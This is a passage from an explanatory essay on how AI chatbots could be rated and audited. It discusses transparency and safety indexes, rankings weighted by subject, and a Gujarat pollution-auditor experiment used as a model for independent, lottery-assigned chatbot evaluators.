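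In 2025 the average fell back to 41, partly because of stricter and newer criteria, but companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on each company's own priorities rather than industry-wide incentives. Low scores apparently don't hurt companies enough to change those priorities.

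The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, gives companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index, like those on the restaurant cards. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got more than a C+ in the latest edition, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. The grades didn't prevent this, though the companies might have weakened their commitments further without the index.

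Neither index measures accuracy. A company could disclose everything about an assistant that gives bad tax advice, and most users of a chatbot never notice the effects of an undisclosed training set. A rating of the answers themselves might therefore influence customers more. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people made better use of AI systems when they could see each system's accuracy score.

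Forcing companies to publish doesn't always work either. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one. Several much smaller developers had, and four of the five summaries they examined were good enough to pass. Los Angeles had an easier task because anyone walking past a restaurant could see whether its grade card was there.

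### Rankings that users weight for themselves

Anyone who produces a single overall rating has to decide how much each subject counts. Suppose testers publish separate results for tax, writing and programming, and the potter gives tax 70% of the weight, writing 30% and programming none.

| | Tax | Writing | Programming | Equal weights | The potter's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 70% | 85% | 95% | 83% | 74.5% |
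| Assistant B | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 87% |

Tool A leads the general ranking, but tool B is much better for someone with tax questions. Dividing results by subject leaves fewer questions behind each score. With 100 tax questions, the margin of error is about nine points for A's tax score and six for B's, so the test can show a 20-point gap but not a five-point one.

*Who Defines "Best"?* applied this idea to about 136,000 votes on 53 models from Arena. Programming and software questions made up about 30% of the total, far more than most people's own use would justify. More than 1,000 of the messages were greetings, such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner for 79% of them.

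The models' ranking varied a lot by subject. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data. The correlation between the overall and subject rankings was above 0.93 for home maintenance but 0.76 for simple questions and quick facts. An overall rank is therefore a weaker guide for someone who mostly wants facts than for someone who wants help with home maintenance.

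The researchers then built a tool that lets people choose subjects, give some of them extra weight, and see how the ranking changes. People can also open examples of the questions behind a score. Ten people tried it in 45-minute sessions, each picking the best of ten models for a particular job. One had thought Claude Opus was the best model, but found Gemini Pro did better on the subjects that mattered for the job. Another saw that the model Kimi had won every vote in one category of maths teaching, but ignored this because there were so few votes.

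All ten participants had developed or evaluated AI, or had comparable experience, so they were better prepared than most users to notice a small sample. The study also didn't test whether they chose a better model than they would have from the ordinary ranking.

A larger problem is that the tool still relies on votes. When one answer to a maths question was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. Their mistakes included calculations involving discounts and taxes. If the potter gave more weight to questions like hers, she could be relying more heavily on other people's errors. The tool would be much more useful to her if it used answers that tax specialists had marked.

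### Who should test, and who should pay?

AI companies could afford to pay those specialists, but an evaluator who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this dependence can matter. Factories there with high pollution potential must hire an auditor, who measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of these auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

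Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit. For one common air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

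The changes cut false readings by about 80%. Auditors who worked for both groups of factories reported more honestly under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also reduced their pollution, especially those that had polluted most. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

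In a similar system for chatbots, AI companies would pay into a fund, and an independent body would choose evaluators by lot and pay them a fixed fee. A second team would re-mark a random fifth of the answers. If an evaluator had deliberately passed ten wrong answers, the second team would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) of seeing at least one of them.

The comparison with Gujarat has limits. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, and a second accountant can check a tax answer, but honest markers may disagree about whether an answer on immigration is fair, as the broadcasters in the EBU's study probably did. A different mark therefore wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated. Factory owners also had more to fear, because the regulator could close their factories. A company with a poor chatbot rating might lose only a few customers, many of whom pay nothing. There are also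 only a few large AI companies, so evaluators might hope to work for one of them later, even if a lottery decided which one they tested now.

Evaluators who take no money from AI companies avoid some of these problems but have others. A consumer group that depends on its members has good reason to serve them, but it may only be able to afford a short test. Fact-checkers know how to trace a false claim, though not necessarily how to judge legal advice. News organisations compete with chatbots for readers. University researchers often describe their methods in detail but may publish too late to be useful. Some researchers also have ties to the industry, including those at Cohere who studied Arena.

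An adequate test need not be very expensive. Suppose specialists mark 400 tax answers from each of five assistants and spend five minutes on each. That takes about 167 hours and costs about £10,000 at £60 an hour. For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the margin of error would be about three points. Writing the questions and repeating the test when the models change would add to the cost, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of what it costs to build a leading model.

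Testers don't need a company's permission to ask its chatbot ordinary questions, and if they use the public app, the company can't easily prepare a special version for them. Studies of how companies work depend much more on the companies' cooperation. The transparency index covers 13 companies, and its researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of them. Outsiders also can't see whether a company has changed its model since the test or told the assistant to favour its own products.

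Forethought wants audits to cover how tools work inside as well as how they behave. Its *AI tools for collective epistemics* describes a rigorously tested assistant with an optional "pedantic mode", in which it avoids even ambiguously misleading statements. Forethought expects audits to discourage people from building misleading tools, and hopes that evaluations published by organisations with little money will give richer developers better incentives.

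These incentives depend on people seeing the results, and a small organisation can't reach hundreds of millions of users by advertising. It might do better to test one subject thoroughly and publish the results where people who need them already look. The potter is unlikely to search for an index of AI companies, but in the month before her tax return is due, she might read a table in her craft association's newsletter that shows how five assistants scored on small traders' tax.
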